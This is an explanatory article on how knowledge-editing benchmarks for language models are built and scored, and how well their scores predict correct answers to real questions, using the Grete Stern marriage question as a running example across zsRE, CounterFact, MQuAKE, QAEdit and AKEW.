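# Benchmarks for model editing: how well test scores predict real question answering

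## What it means to edit a model, and what a benchmark score claims

A large language model holds factual information in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some of that information is wrong from the start and some goes out of date, but retraining the model to fix it takes a lot of time and computing power. Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes chosen facts in a trained model without full retraining. Researchers compare editing techniques on benchmarks, which list facts to change and questions to ask the model afterwards, and they often report success rates close to 100%. A developer who wants to correct a deployed model needs to know whether such a rate predicts correct answers to real questions.

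This section uses the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?" as its example throughout. The question comes from QAEdit, a benchmark that Yang, Sun and colleagues introduced in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), and the reference answer is Horacio Coppola. Suppose a model names someone else. An editor, which in this literature is a piece of software, takes the question and the answer the model should give, and returns a changed model.

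Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, set out a definition of this operation that later work largely follows. Write *f* for the original model, xₑ for the edit prompt (the question about Stern) and yₑ for the edit target ("Horacio Coppola"). An edit is a pair (xₑ, yₑ) for which f(xₑ) ≠ yₑ, and the editor has to produce a model f′ for which f′(xₑ) = yₑ. That condition alone is too easy, since a model that answered "Horacio Coppola" to every question would meet it. So the definition also sorts other inputs into those the edit should affect, I(xₑ, yₑ), and those it should leave alone, O(xₑ, yₑ):

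f′(x) = yₑ if x is in I(xₑ, yₑ)
f′(x) = f(x) if x is in O(xₑ, yₑ)

Removing knowledge also modifies a model, and *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) groups it with inserting and modifying knowledge. The focus here, however, is on changed facts.

### The four measures

Four scores measure how close an edited model comes to this ideal. In the table, f′(x) is the edited model's most probable answer to prompt x (argmaxᵧ f′(y | x) in the papers), and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Each score is the average of these values over its set of questions.

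| Measure | Set of questions | Score for one question | Question in the Stern case | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | the edit prompts themselves | 1[f′(xₑ) = yₑ] | To whom was Grete Stern married? | Horacio Coppola |
| Generalization | N(xₑ, yₑ): rewordings of the edit prompt | 1[f′(x) = yₑ] | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | Horacio Coppola |
| Locality | O(xₑ, yₑ): unrelated questions | 1[f′(x) = f(x)] | When was the clock tower built in London? | whatever the model answered before the edit |
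| Portability | P(xₑ, yₑ): questions that depend on the edited fact | 1[f′(x) = y], where y follows from the edit | To whom was Horacio Coppola married? | Grete Stern |

Names vary between papers. Some use "efficacy" for reliability and "specificity" for locality, and Zhang and colleagues combine reliability and generalization into a single figure, "edit success".

The locality formula compares the model's outputs before and after the edit, regardless of whether they are correct. QAEdit stores 1859 as the correct date for the clock tower, but a model that outputs 1870 both before and after the edit gets a perfect locality score on that item. Some papers compare the output with the reference answer instead, so two locality figures may not measure the same thing.

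Yao and colleagues added the last measure, portability, because the rewordings in common use often changed only a few words. It has three parts. One replaces the subject's name with an alias, another reverses the relation, as in the table, and a "one-hop" part asks for something that follows from the new fact together with another fact the model already holds. In their example, after an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model should place his student years in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. QAEdit leaves portability out on the ground that it tests reasoning, so the last question in the table follows the pattern of Yao and colleagues. That question is slightly awkward because they limited reversed questions to suitable relations, such as one-to-one ones, and a person can marry more than once.

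All four scores depend on how many edits the model has received by the time of the test. In the usual procedure, as Yao and colleagues describe it, researchers make one edit, test the model and undo the edit before going on to the next item. In sequential editing, the edits accumulate. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, apply the same four formulas to the model after *t* edits and ask about all *t* of them, which is a much harder test.

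### Families of methods

Locate-then-edit methods look for the weights that matter most to a fact and change them. In *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) scrambled the subject's name inside GPT-2 XL, restored internal states one at a time, and found that certain middle layers were decisive for recovering the right answer. Their method, ROME, treats one such layer as a lookup table and alters it so that the internal code for "Grete Stern" retrieves a value that leads to the answer "Horacio Coppola", while disturbing the other entries as little as possible. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts at once. Before applying a change, AlphaEdit removes any part of it that would alter the layer's output for knowledge the edit should preserve.

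MEND trains a second, smaller network on example edits to turn the weight change that ordinary fine-tuning would make into a more precise one. This training can take hours, but each edit afterward is very fast.

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, is the simplest approach. The most common version in the comparisons, FT-M, trains a single layer to predict the words of the edit target and computes no loss on the prompt.

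GRACE and WISE add memory and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a codebook of internal states and their replacements, and when a question produces a state that matches an entry, it substitutes the replacement. WISE keeps edited content in a side memory, and a router sends each question to either that memory or the original one.

A retrieval baseline leaves the model itself unchanged. The version in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) stores each edit as a sentence, finds the four stored sentences closest to the incoming question, and adds them to the prompt ahead of the question. The model then reads that Stern married Coppola just before it answers.

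### How a tester obtains the answer

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The four formulas compare a whole answer with a target but don't specify how the tester gets that answer from tokens. In autoregressive decoding, the model generates text as it does in normal use, with each token it picks added to the input for the next, until it reaches a stopping point. In teacher forcing, the tester feeds in the correct preceding tokens, regardless of what the model would have picked.

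Suppose the correct answer, "Horacio Coppola", consists of four tokens and the edited model gets the first one wrong. Under autoregressive decoding, the model continues from the wrong token and will probably name another man. With teacher forcing, the tester replaces the wrong token with the correct one, and the model may then predict the other three correctly, for an average token accuracy of 75%.

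The two procedures partly agree when the score is perfect. If every token of the target ranks first given the correct tokens before it, a model that always picks its top-ranked token will write exactly that target in response to the same prompt. A perfect teacher-forced score is therefore evidence about the model's response to that prompt, but not about its response to a different prompt or about what it would write after the target's last token, where the test stops. According to Yang and colleagues, such scoring practices are the main reason that methods averaging 96.8% under customary scoring average 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat under ordinary question-answering evaluation.

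### Three claims behind one score

A reader who sees "99% reliability" might conclude that the model can produce the target string, that it answers users correctly, or that it has replaced the old fact. These claims need different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the edited model produces the new answer, and some scores don't support even that. On CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false edits, the edited model passes if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one, according to Pohl and colleagues. Under this kind of scoring, a model could pass by ranking Coppola above the wrong husband it used to name, even if it ranked a third man above both. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to scores that track changes in probability, arguing that users of an editing method want the model to generate the desired output.

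Answering users correctly requires more than passing a benchmark. People word a question in their own way, often inside a longer conversation or after instructions, and they read the whole reply. If the model writes "Horacio Coppola" and then adds a sentence saying Stern married someone else, a test that cuts the reply off at the length of the target will miss the error. Generalization scores cover some of the variation in wording, to the extent that the test's rewordings resemble what people type.

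The most ambitious claim is that an edit replaces the old fact, and it appeared early. Meng and colleagues open their paper with the observation that "*Knowing* differs from *saying*". A model taught that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome might learn the new location or might only repeat the sentence. They asked for an edit that overrides the old fact, changes related facts to match and leaves unrelated ones alone. In one encouraging example, they made the Rome edit to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and asked how to get from Berlin to the Eiffel Tower. The model suggested a train to Rome, although the prompt did not mention Rome.

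When Yao and colleagues applied ROME to GPT-J in 2023, the edits averaged 99.2% for reliability and 94.9% for generalization on the question-answering benchmark ZsRE. Accuracy was much lower on the portability questions they had added to the benchmark: 37.4% when an alias replaced the subject's name, 46.4% on reversed relations and 50.9% on one-hop questions. The one-hop failures may not be entirely due to the edits. Yao and colleagues had filtered out linked facts that the model could not already recall, so a missing second fact is unlikely to explain the failures, but a small model may be poor at combining two facts even when it can recall both. This explanation fits the alias result less well, since those questions only require the model to recognize the same subject under another name.

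A system can also answer users correctly without having replaced the old fact. With the retrieval baseline, the model outputs "Horacio Coppola" when the right sentence is in the prompt and the old answer when it isn't, because the weights have not changed. That may be acceptable to someone running a question-answering service, but it matters more to someone who releases the weights for others to run. Zhang and colleagues count it as an advantage of weight editing that a user with access to the weights cannot bypass the change. Weight editing also adds no retrieval step or longer prompt to each query. However, a reliability score alone does not show whether a given method has replaced the old fact.

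### Whether the test measures what it is said to measure

Psychologists say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a construct, unlike a person's height, is a quantity nobody can measure directly. A tester can see whether a model wrote "Horacio Coppola", but whether it now "knows" whom Stern married is a construct, which the tester has to infer from the model's behaviour over many different questions.

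*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) provides the most extensive evidence on how language-model benchmarks handle this. The team filtered 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, first by keyword and then with an automatic screen, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 445 benchmark papers. For each paper, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon the benchmark is supposed to capture, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim the paper makes from the result. In the Stern case, the phenomenon is updated knowledge of a marriage, the task is to answer a question about it, the metric is some kind of match with "Horacio Coppola", and the claim might be any of the three above.

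In the review, 53.4% of papers offered evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. The most common metric was exact matching against a reference answer, which 81.3% used. These figures are somewhat uncertain because two reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and the 53.4% includes any paper that argued for validity, however weak the argument. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, so it gives a base rate for the field, but a case against any particular editing benchmark needs evidence about that benchmark.

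Two of the kinds of validity that Bean and colleagues distinguish bear most directly on editing scores. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same thing agree. If a token-by-token match and a judgment of the full written reply both measure successful editing, they should rank the methods in roughly the same order. Predictive validity means that scores predict performance outside the test. If a method scores 99% on stored prompts, the edited model should answer nearly all real questions about the edited facts correctly, and a method that beats another on the benchmark should also beat it in use.

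## How source material is turned into edit targets

How well an editing score predicts performance on real questions depends partly on the test items. Most benchmarks begin with a knowledge base, usually Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Grete Stern, spouse, Horacio Coppola). To make a test item from a triple, benchmark builders have to turn it into a question, decide what the edited model should answer, reword the question to test generalization, and find unrelated questions to test locality. They want thousands of items, so they automate most of this work, and the items can end up fairly different from the corrections that a person running a model would want to make.

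### Question templates: zsRE

The oldest dataset in common use, zsRE (short for Zero-Shot Relation Extraction), was designed for a different task. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension*, Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017) wanted programs to read a sentence and fill a gap in a knowledge base, such as the university where someone studied. They phrased each gap as a question, so a program could fill it by answering, for example, "Where did Turing study?" from a sentence about Turing.

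They started from WikiReading, an earlier dataset that pairs Wikidata triples with the Wikipedia article about each subject, and picked the first sentence that contained both the subject and the answer. They paid crowd workers to write a set of questions for each relation instead of for each fact. A worker saw four sentences with the subject replaced by "x" and the answer underlined, and had to write a question about x that the underlined words would answer in every sentence. For the relation "country", "In which country is x?" works, while "Where is x?" could also be answered with "North America". Other workers tested the questions on new sentences, and the team dropped any that got the right answer in fewer than six cases out of ten. This left 1,192 question templates for 120 relations. The templates for "spouse" include "Who is x's spouse?", "Who did x marry?" and "Who is x married to?"

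The main advantage of templates is their low cost. The whole exercise cost about $1,250, and filling the templates with names produced more than 30 million examples. A builder also knows exactly where the subject appears in each question, which matters later. But each template uses the same wording for every subject, even when it doesn't fit. For example, "Who is x married to?" becomes "Who is Grete Stern married to?", which uses the present tense even though Stern died in 1999.

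*Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (De Cao, Aziz and Titov, 2021) was the first paper to reuse zsRE for editing, according to Meng and colleagues. The sentence that contained the answer was no longer needed, because the model now had to answer from its weights. The paper describes each edit by a question, the model's current answer, and an alternative answer that the edited model should prefer. Its example corrects an error, changing the model's answer for the capital of Namibia from "Namibia" to "Windhoek", but the definition does not require the alternative to be true.

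Mitchell and colleagues, who developed MEND, later gave each item a locality question by drawing another item at random. This takes little effort, and the question is almost certain to be unrelated to the edit. It is also an easy test, since an edit is more likely to disturb facts about similar subjects than facts about unrelated ones.

Meng and colleagues print one complete zsRE record. The edit prompt is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?", and the target is 1958. The locality question is "When did the wave hill walk off end", and the answer is 16 August 1975. The edit prompt is reworded as "What year was the date for the launch of the Panzer 58?", which is unnatural English and may also change the meaning, since a tank's launch may not be the same event as its commissioning.

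### True and false targets: CounterFact

The Panzer 58 record has a true target, and Meng and colleagues state that all the zsRE records do. But *Retrieval-augmented Multilingual Knowledge Editing* (2023) uses a common zsRE test set of 1,038 items in which the targets are counterfactual alternatives to the model's answer. Some questions in that set appear more than once with different targets, so the team had to cut it to 743 items before storing them all together. These duplicates do no harm if researchers undo each edit before making the next one, but in sequential editing they require the model to hold two answers to one question. So when two papers both report a score on "zsRE", one may have tested edits that correct the model's answers while the other tested edits that introduce errors.

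Meng and colleagues deliberately used false targets in CounterFact. Hase and colleagues had observed in 2021 that the usual benchmarks often tested changes that the model already rated as likely, which made editing look easier than it is. Unedited GPT-2 XL scored only 22.2% on zsRE, so the complaint was not that models could already answer its questions. A false statement that the model rates as unlikely requires a larger change, and a correct answer afterwards is less likely to come from what the model had partly learned before the edit. False targets reduce this problem but do not remove it. Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of CounterFact cases, coincidentally the same figure as its zsRE score, and GPT-J did so in 16.3%.

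The builders started from ParaRel, a collection of Wikidata triples with several hand-written sentence templates for each relation. One triple is (Gazi University, headquarters location, Ankara). A randomly chosen template supplies the edit prompt, the unfinished sentence "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The builders sampled the edit target, Glasgow, from the other objects of the same relation. Two more templates supply rewordings of the prompt, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". To test locality, the builders used a database query to find other subjects that share the original answer, in this case organizations based in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent. The record includes ten prompts about these subjects, for which the answer should still be Ankara after the edit. It also includes hand-written openings for longer texts, such as "The headquarters of Gazi University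 is surrounded by restaurants including". The dataset has 21,919 such records.

This procedure yields locality prompts much closer to the edit than those in zsRE, and its false targets never go out of date. However, the edits are unrealistic, since nobody running a model would want to change Gazi University's location to Glasgow. Templates can also remove context that a fact needs to be clear. In one record, the musician Frank Jakobsen plays "pastoral", which in Wikidata refers to a kind of music. After a ROME edit, GPT-J generated text saying that Jakobsen had spent a long time "grazing livestock in pastoral meadows". It is hard to blame the editing method for this output, because the prompt doesn't mention music.

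Zeng, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *FAME*, object to all false targets because they defeat the purpose of editing. A model with an outdated answer about the US president, for example, ends up with a different wrong answer. Their benchmark has 128,000 items built from true facts in Wikidata and DBpedia, a similar database. They checked 100 triples by hand and found 96% correct. ChatGPT wrote the question templates, 97.4% of which were accurate, and the researchers corrected the rest. The items still come from templates, so FAME changes the truth of the targets more than the kind of questions asked.

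The objection matters less when the score is used to compare how well two editors overwrite a fact. A false target is reasonable for that purpose, and in some ways better than a true one, because the model may already have learned part of a true answer. A false target is less suitable for predicting how often a correction will work, because it conflicts with everything else the model has learned about the subject, while the correction of a plain mistake may agree with the rest of that knowledge. Researchers still rely on the older datasets. *MetaKE* (2026), for example, tests a new editing method on both zsRE and CounterFact.

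### Chains of facts: MQuAKE

If the British prime minister changes, so does the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built *MQUAKE*, a benchmark of such multi-hop questions, from Wikidata. They kept only 37 common relations, chosen by hand, and the 20% of entities that Wikipedia articles link to most often. From these they sampled chains of two, three or four facts, in which the object of one fact is the subject of the next. Their rules excluded chains that looped back on themselves or used the same relation twice, for example, and allowed only companies and organizations to have headquarters.

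Next they showed GPT-J eight example questions with answers, asked it about each fact, and discarded any chain with a fact it could not recall. GPT-3.5 then wrote three questions for each remaining chain, with instructions to mention only the first entity. Finally, they replaced one or more objects in the chain with random objects of the same relation, followed the altered chain to its new end, and kept the item only if the final answer had changed.

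One finished item begins with three true facts: Andrew Stanton created WALL-E, Stanton works for Pixar, and Pixar has its headquarters in Emeryville. The edits make James Watt the creator of WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow, Watt's employer, to Beijing. The question is "In which city is the headquarters of the employer of WALL-E's creator located?", and the answer should change from Emeryville to Beijing. The record stores the edits, three questions, the old and new answers, and the chains of facts before and after the edits, but no locality questions. Zhong and colleagues phrased the edits using hand-written sentence openings, which for the spouse relation would give "Grete Stern is married to".

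The recall filter lets a tester rule out missing knowledge of the other facts when an edited model fails a multi-hop question. But it also means that every original fact is one the model already answered correctly, about a well-known subject, whereas an operator edits facts the model gets wrong. The filter also rules out missing knowledge only for GPT-J. Vicuna-7B, the other model in the paper, could recall all the facts in only 62.4% of the chains before any edit, so some of its failures do come from missing knowledge.

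Zhong and colleagues had a language model write the questions, which gave more variety than templates could. They considered the questions good enough for testing editing methods but did not claim they were natural. One sample question in the paper is which continent contains the country where the writer of a certain Daredevil comic is a citizen. The automatic steps also let through some faulty items, which auditors later counted.

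A smaller part of the benchmark, MQuAKE-T, uses real changes. Zhong and colleagues compared Wikidata from April 2021 with Wikidata from April 2023 and found that most differences were only changes in how items were classified. The *Encyclopédie*, for instance, had changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work". So they hand-picked six relations in which a difference probably reflected a change in the world. All 1,868 resulting items are about who holds a position, such as head of state. These targets are true, but they cover a narrow part of what goes out of date. WikiBigEdit, a later benchmark, draws real changes from Wikidata on a much larger scale.

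### Ordinary questions: QAEdit

Yang and colleagues reversed the usual order by building QAEdit from questions that already had answers. Its 19,249 items come from three general question-answering benchmarks: 3,610 from Natural Questions, 11,313 from TriviaQA and 4,326 from SimpleQA. They use each question as an edit prompt and its reference answer as the edit target.

GPT-4 filled in two of the other fields. It extracted the subject from each question, using five examples, and wrote the rewording. For locality, Yang and colleagues added a random question from the zsRE locality set.

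Yang and colleagues then put the questions to the unedited model and kept only those it got wrong: 12,715 for Llama-2-7b-chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7b and 10,467 for Llama-3-8b. The most important gain is that every edit now corrects a mistake that this particular model makes, with the reference answer as the target. This filter is the opposite of MQuAKE's and much closer to an operator's situation.

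The added fields lose some of this realism. Yang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to keep a neutral tone when rewording, avoid phrases such as "Could you tell me", and produce "a structured question". People do type "could you tell me", so the generalization score leaves out a kind of variation that a deployed model will certainly encounter. Yang and colleagues checked some of the rewordings by hand and found them good, but did not report a count. The locality questions come from zsRE, so they have the same weakness as they do there.

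The items fall into ten categories, from "Art & Culture" (5,277 items) down to "Economics & Business" (463) and "Others" (317). The two largest, "Art & Culture" and "History & Politics", make up almost half. Yang and colleagues think this imbalance reflects what users care about. It may equally be because 59% of the items come from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions.

### Why an edit needs a subject

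QAEdit has a subject field because locate-then-edit methods cannot work without one. Fine-tuning needs only text to train on, so an ordinary question and answer would be enough. Meng and colleagues found that a model's recall of a fact depends heavily on its internal state at the last token of the subject's name, so ROME makes its change there. It runs the model on short texts that end in "Grete Stern" and records the state inside the chosen layer at the last token of the name. The average of these states is the key under which the layer will store the new fact. When Meng and colleagues tried the edit at earlier or later tokens, it generalized poorly, affected other subjects, or both.

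The editor must know which words in the prompt are the subject, and the instructions to GPT-4 required an exact copy of them, including capitalization. This is trivial with a template, because the builder put the name there. Ordinary questions can be harder. Yang and colleagues illustrate their extraction prompt with "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", where the person the fact is about is the answer and so isn't named in the question. The natural choice of subject is the prize, but an edit stored under "Nobel Prize in physics" might well affect questions about other years.

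A deployed system that used ROME or MEMIT would need another model to find the subject of every incoming correction, and an error at that point could put the new fact in the wrong place. Benchmarks that supply the subject leave this source of error out of their scores. QAEdit partly includes it, since GPT-4's mistakes lower the scores of the methods that rely on the subjects it identifies, but an operator might not have so capable a model. The subject has to be identified only when making an edit, because the altered layer then responds to the name by itself.

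### Updates that arrive as running text

People usually learn that a fact has changed from an article, and articles do not label their subjects and objects. To test how editing methods work when they have to start from text, *AKEW* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) compares three settings for the same facts: a single clean triple, a passage that contains the fact, and a list of triples that ChatGPT extracted from the passage.

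No real passages exist for the false facts in CounterFact and MQuAKE, so ChatGPT wrote a Wikipedia-style paragraph for each fact. ChatGPT then checked that each paragraph matched its fact, and people removed the ones that did not. A third dataset, WikiUpdate, uses real changes. Wu and colleagues searched the September 2023 version of Wikidata, where many facts have start and end dates, for subjects whose object had changed since April 2021. They used the opening summaries of the subject's and object's Wikipedia pages as the passages.

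One WikiUpdate record has "United Kingdom" as its subject and "head of government" as its relation. The old object is Boris Johnson, whose term ran from 24 July 2019 to 6 September 2022, and the new one is Rishi Sunak, whose term starts on 25 October 2022 and has no end date. The question is "Who is the head of government of United Kingdom?" The passage first describes Sunak as a British politician who has served as prime minister since 2022, and the extracted triples give his date of birth, occupation and office. The record omits Liz Truss, who was prime minister between them, because the procedure compares only the holder at the starting date with the latest holder.

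The table gives the percentage of edits to GPT-J that succeeded when made one at a time. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. IKE puts the new fact and worked examples in the prompt without changing the weights, so it belongs with the retrieval baselines.

| Method | CounterFact: triple | Passage | Extracted triples | WikiUpdate: triple | Passage | Extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
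| LoRA | 86.0 | 17.9 | 21.2 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| ROME | 99.6 | cannot use | 16.7 | 99.6 | cannot use | 2.3 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | cannot use | 16.3 | 99.8 | cannot use | 2.3 |
| IKE | 89.6 | 74.2 | 47.1 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |

ROME and MEMIT drop from near-perfect scores to almost zero when the triples are extracted from real text. Poor extraction explains only part of the drop. Wu and colleagues examined 100 failed MEMIT edits on CounterFact and attributed 22 to incomplete or ambiguous triples. In the other 78, the edited model gave the old answer or, more often, an irrelevant one. They attribute these failures to the number of related triples in each edit.

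The Sunak record suggests a further cause. Rishi Sunak is the subject of the extracted triple about his office, but the test question is about the United Kingdom. ROME stores a fact under its subject's name, and Meng and colleagues warn that it does so in one direction only, so an edit under "Rishi Sunak" may not change the answer to a question about who governs the United Kingdom. This would fit the lower scores on WikiUpdate, where passages are often about the new object, although Wu and colleagues point to the longer passages and more complex triples.

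IKE does much better with passages because the model can read the text when it answers. Its score on WikiUpdate passages falls from 76.1% to 62.0% when the store holds all the edits and IKE has to find the right one.

These passages are still tidier than news reports, and *AKEW* does not test rewordings or unrelated facts. Real updates also go out of date. Sunak, for example, left office in July 2024. Wu and colleagues point out that Mistral 7B, which they also tested, may already have known some of the "new" facts because it had training data from after April 2021.

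Researchers have since developed editors specifically for passages, but a model that can reproduce an edited passage may still fail to recall single facts from it. In *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (October 2026), Wu, Zhang and colleagues edited passages into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one passage at a time. They then tested recall of the whole passage, using the prompt from the edit, and of single facts in it. With plain fine-tuning (FT-M) on one of their three benchmarks, the edited Llama model reproduced the passage perfectly, scoring 100.0% on a measure of word overlap, but gave the complete key phrase for only 34.8% of the single facts. For μKE and UnKE, two editors designed for passages, the single-fact figures were 19.6% and 16.7%. The best result for an unmodified editor on this model was 71.2%, for LoRA on the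 benchmark derived from CounterFact.

Facts later in the passage were harder to recall. The proposed explanation is that the editor trains the model to predict each word from the correct words before it. By the end of a passage, the earlier sentences make the rest fairly easy to guess, so the training signal for those facts is weak. In support, the team found that the unedited Qwen model predicted later text more easily, even after they shuffled the sentences. Their remedy disrupts the model's position information for the earlier text during editing. It improved the word-overlap score for single facts in all 30 combinations of editor, model and benchmark, by 4.4 points on average, but most of the gap remained.

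A benchmark that tested only whether the model could reproduce the passage would therefore show nearly perfect editing, while a user with a specific question would often get a wrong answer. Even tests of single facts can involve one more conversion. The test items in AKEW's 975 CounterFact entries are sentences to complete, which *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) first turns into questions using a language model.

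### One fact through three pipelines

The Stern marriage is an example of what each approach stores. The QAEdit column is the actual record. The zsRE column contains the published spouse templates, filled in for this marriage, and the locality question from the Panzer 58 record. The text column has a short passage written for this example in AKEW's layout.

| Field | Template (zsRE) | Question set (QAEdit) | Text (AKEW) |
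|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (Grete Stern, spouse, Horacio Coppola) | A question with its reference answer | The same triple, and a passage: "Grete Stern was a German-born photographer who worked in Argentina. She married Horacio Coppola." |
| Subject | Grete Stern, from the triple | Grete Stern, extracted by GPT-4 | Not marked in the passage |
| Edit prompt | Who is Grete Stern married to? | To whom was Grete Stern married? | None: the editor receives the passage or the extracted triples |
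| Edit target | Horacio Coppola, or a false alternative in some versions | Horacio Coppola | Not marked in the passage |
| Extracted triples | None | None | (Grete Stern; was; a German-born photographer), (Grete Stern; worked in; Argentina), (Grete Stern; married; Horacio Coppola) |
| Rewording | Who did Grete Stern marry? | Who was the spouse of Grete Stern? | None |
| Locality question | When did the wave hill walk off end | When was the clock tower built in London? | None |
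| Locality answer | 16 August 1975 | 1859 | None |
| Main test question | Same as the edit prompt | Same as the edit prompt | Who is Grete Stern married to? |

Not every fact fits every pipeline. The CounterFact recipe requires locality prompts about other people married to Coppola, and there are hardly any. WikiUpdate would exclude Coppola's marriage because it did not change after April 2021, even though a model may well get it wrong.

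The last row matters most for interpreting a reliability score. zsRE and QAEdit test the edited model on the same question that was used to edit it. The text pipeline is the only one whose main question uses wording that was not part of the edit, as a user's question nearly always would. The weight-editing methods score worst in that pipeline.

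## How closely the source questions match what people ask

QAEdit's questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which were designed to test reading or recall rather than model editing. Each set leaves out many questions that people ask. Other researchers have also found faults in the reference answers, which QAEdit uses as edit targets.

### Who wrote the questions

Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google. Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) kept queries of at least eight words that several users had entered within a short period, such as "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s". A query also had to match one of five grammatical patterns typical of questions, and Google had to return a Wikipedia page among its top five results. Annotators then rejected questions that were unclear or asked for opinions, and marked a short answer if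 the page contained one. They found a short answer, or a yes or no, for 36% of the examples. QAEdit uses the 3,610 test questions of NQ-Open, a version that keeps only questions with a short answer.

The people who typed these queries presumably wanted the answers. But the selection leaves out short queries, most "how to" questions, queries that only one person made, and topics that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

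For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) gathered about 96,000 questions and answers from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and dropped questions of fewer than four tokens as too simple or too vague. Trivia enthusiasts had written the questions for other people to answer, so they knew the answers and could include clues. One question describes Callan Pinckney as an American whose self-named system became a best-selling series of books and videos, and asks for its genre (fitness). Somebody who had only come across the name would probably ask who Pinckney was. The questions average 14 words, and in a sample of 200, 73.5% contained a phrase that narrowed down what kind of thing the answer was.

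OpenAI built SimpleQA to be difficult. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had human annotators write questions and keep only those that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered incorrectly. Each question also needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time and that someone could have found by the end of 2023, and a second annotator had to reach the same answer independently. A typical question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" These rules exclude facts that GPT-4 reliably knew, which probably include most of what people commonly ask about. They also exclude any fact that might go out of date, although outdated facts are one of the main reasons to edit a model.

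Only 19% of QAEdit's items come from Natural Questions. People wrote the other 81% to test other people or a model.

### Questions with more than one right answer

An edit installs one answer, so it works best when a question has only one. Natural Questions annotators were supposed to reject ambiguous questions, but they had to decide before seeing the Wikipedia page, and many ambiguities only appear once someone looks for the answer. For example, "When did harry potter and the sorcerer's stone movie come out?" could refer to the London premiere on 4 November 2001 or the cinema release on 16 November.

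In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) asked crowd workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 NQ-Open questions. In the test set, which QAEdit uses, 56% of the questions had at least two plausible answers. In a sample of 100 items from the separate development set, the most common ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event (39%). Others included an unclear property (27%), such as whether a count of episodes includes specials, and an unclear person or thing (23%).

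The 56% probably overstates the trouble for users, since someone asking about a film usually means its release in cinemas. Workers also disagreed about which answers were plausible. When Min and colleagues scored one worker's list against another's, agreement averaged 60.8 out of 100. Still, the original annotations show a similar problem. Four experts reviewed a sample of short answers for Kwiatkowski and colleagues and judged 51% clearly correct, 33% correct but debatable, and 16% wrong, meaning the page offered no convincing evidence for them.

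The test set may be worse than the rest. Five annotators saw each test question, and a question qualified if any of them marked a short answer. For 33.9% of the test questions, most of the annotators had marked none. Min and colleagues point out that this rule favours questions whose answers are hard to find. The extra annotators supply an average of 1.8 different reference answers per test question, but a QAEdit record has only one edit target.

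Even those lists of alternatives are incomplete. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) attributes many apparent failures on NQ-Open to credible answers missing from the list.

### Answers that depend on the date or place

*SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) reports that about 16.5% of NQ-Open questions have answers that depend on when or where someone asks them. For each time-dependent question, crowd workers wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one and the dates of the changes. Of the 476 such questions in the test set, 209 (44%) had a new answer by February 2021, although Google's annotators had collected the originals only around 2018. Zhang and Choi deliberately included many questions that Wikipedia answers in a table, such as sports records, and those answers change more often than most. The 44% therefore applies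 only to their sample of time-dependent questions and can't be generalized to NQ-Open as a whole.

The right answer can also depend on where the user is. For "When was the last time states were created?", it is 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria. Zhang and Choi had to create most questions of this kind by deleting place names from existing questions, because annotators tend to reject such questions as ambiguous. But users may well leave out their country, and an edit made for one country would then give users in other countries the wrong answer.

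In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to pick out time-sensitive questions in both older sets and an automated web search to find current answers. By July 2025, the reference answer was out of date for 24.2% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions and 37.1% of those in TriviaQA. These figures are rough, because human reviewers judged the search correct in only about nine in ten cases.

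Time-sensitive questions seem to be much rarer in TriviaQA than in NQ-Open. In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) checked questions from both datasets by hand and removed those with changing answers or evidently wrong references. They removed 590 of 3,610 NQ-Open questions (16%), but only 62 of 2,000 TriviaQA questions (3%). QAEdit uses the same 3,610 NQ-Open questions without removing any.

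### Errors and repetition in SimpleQA

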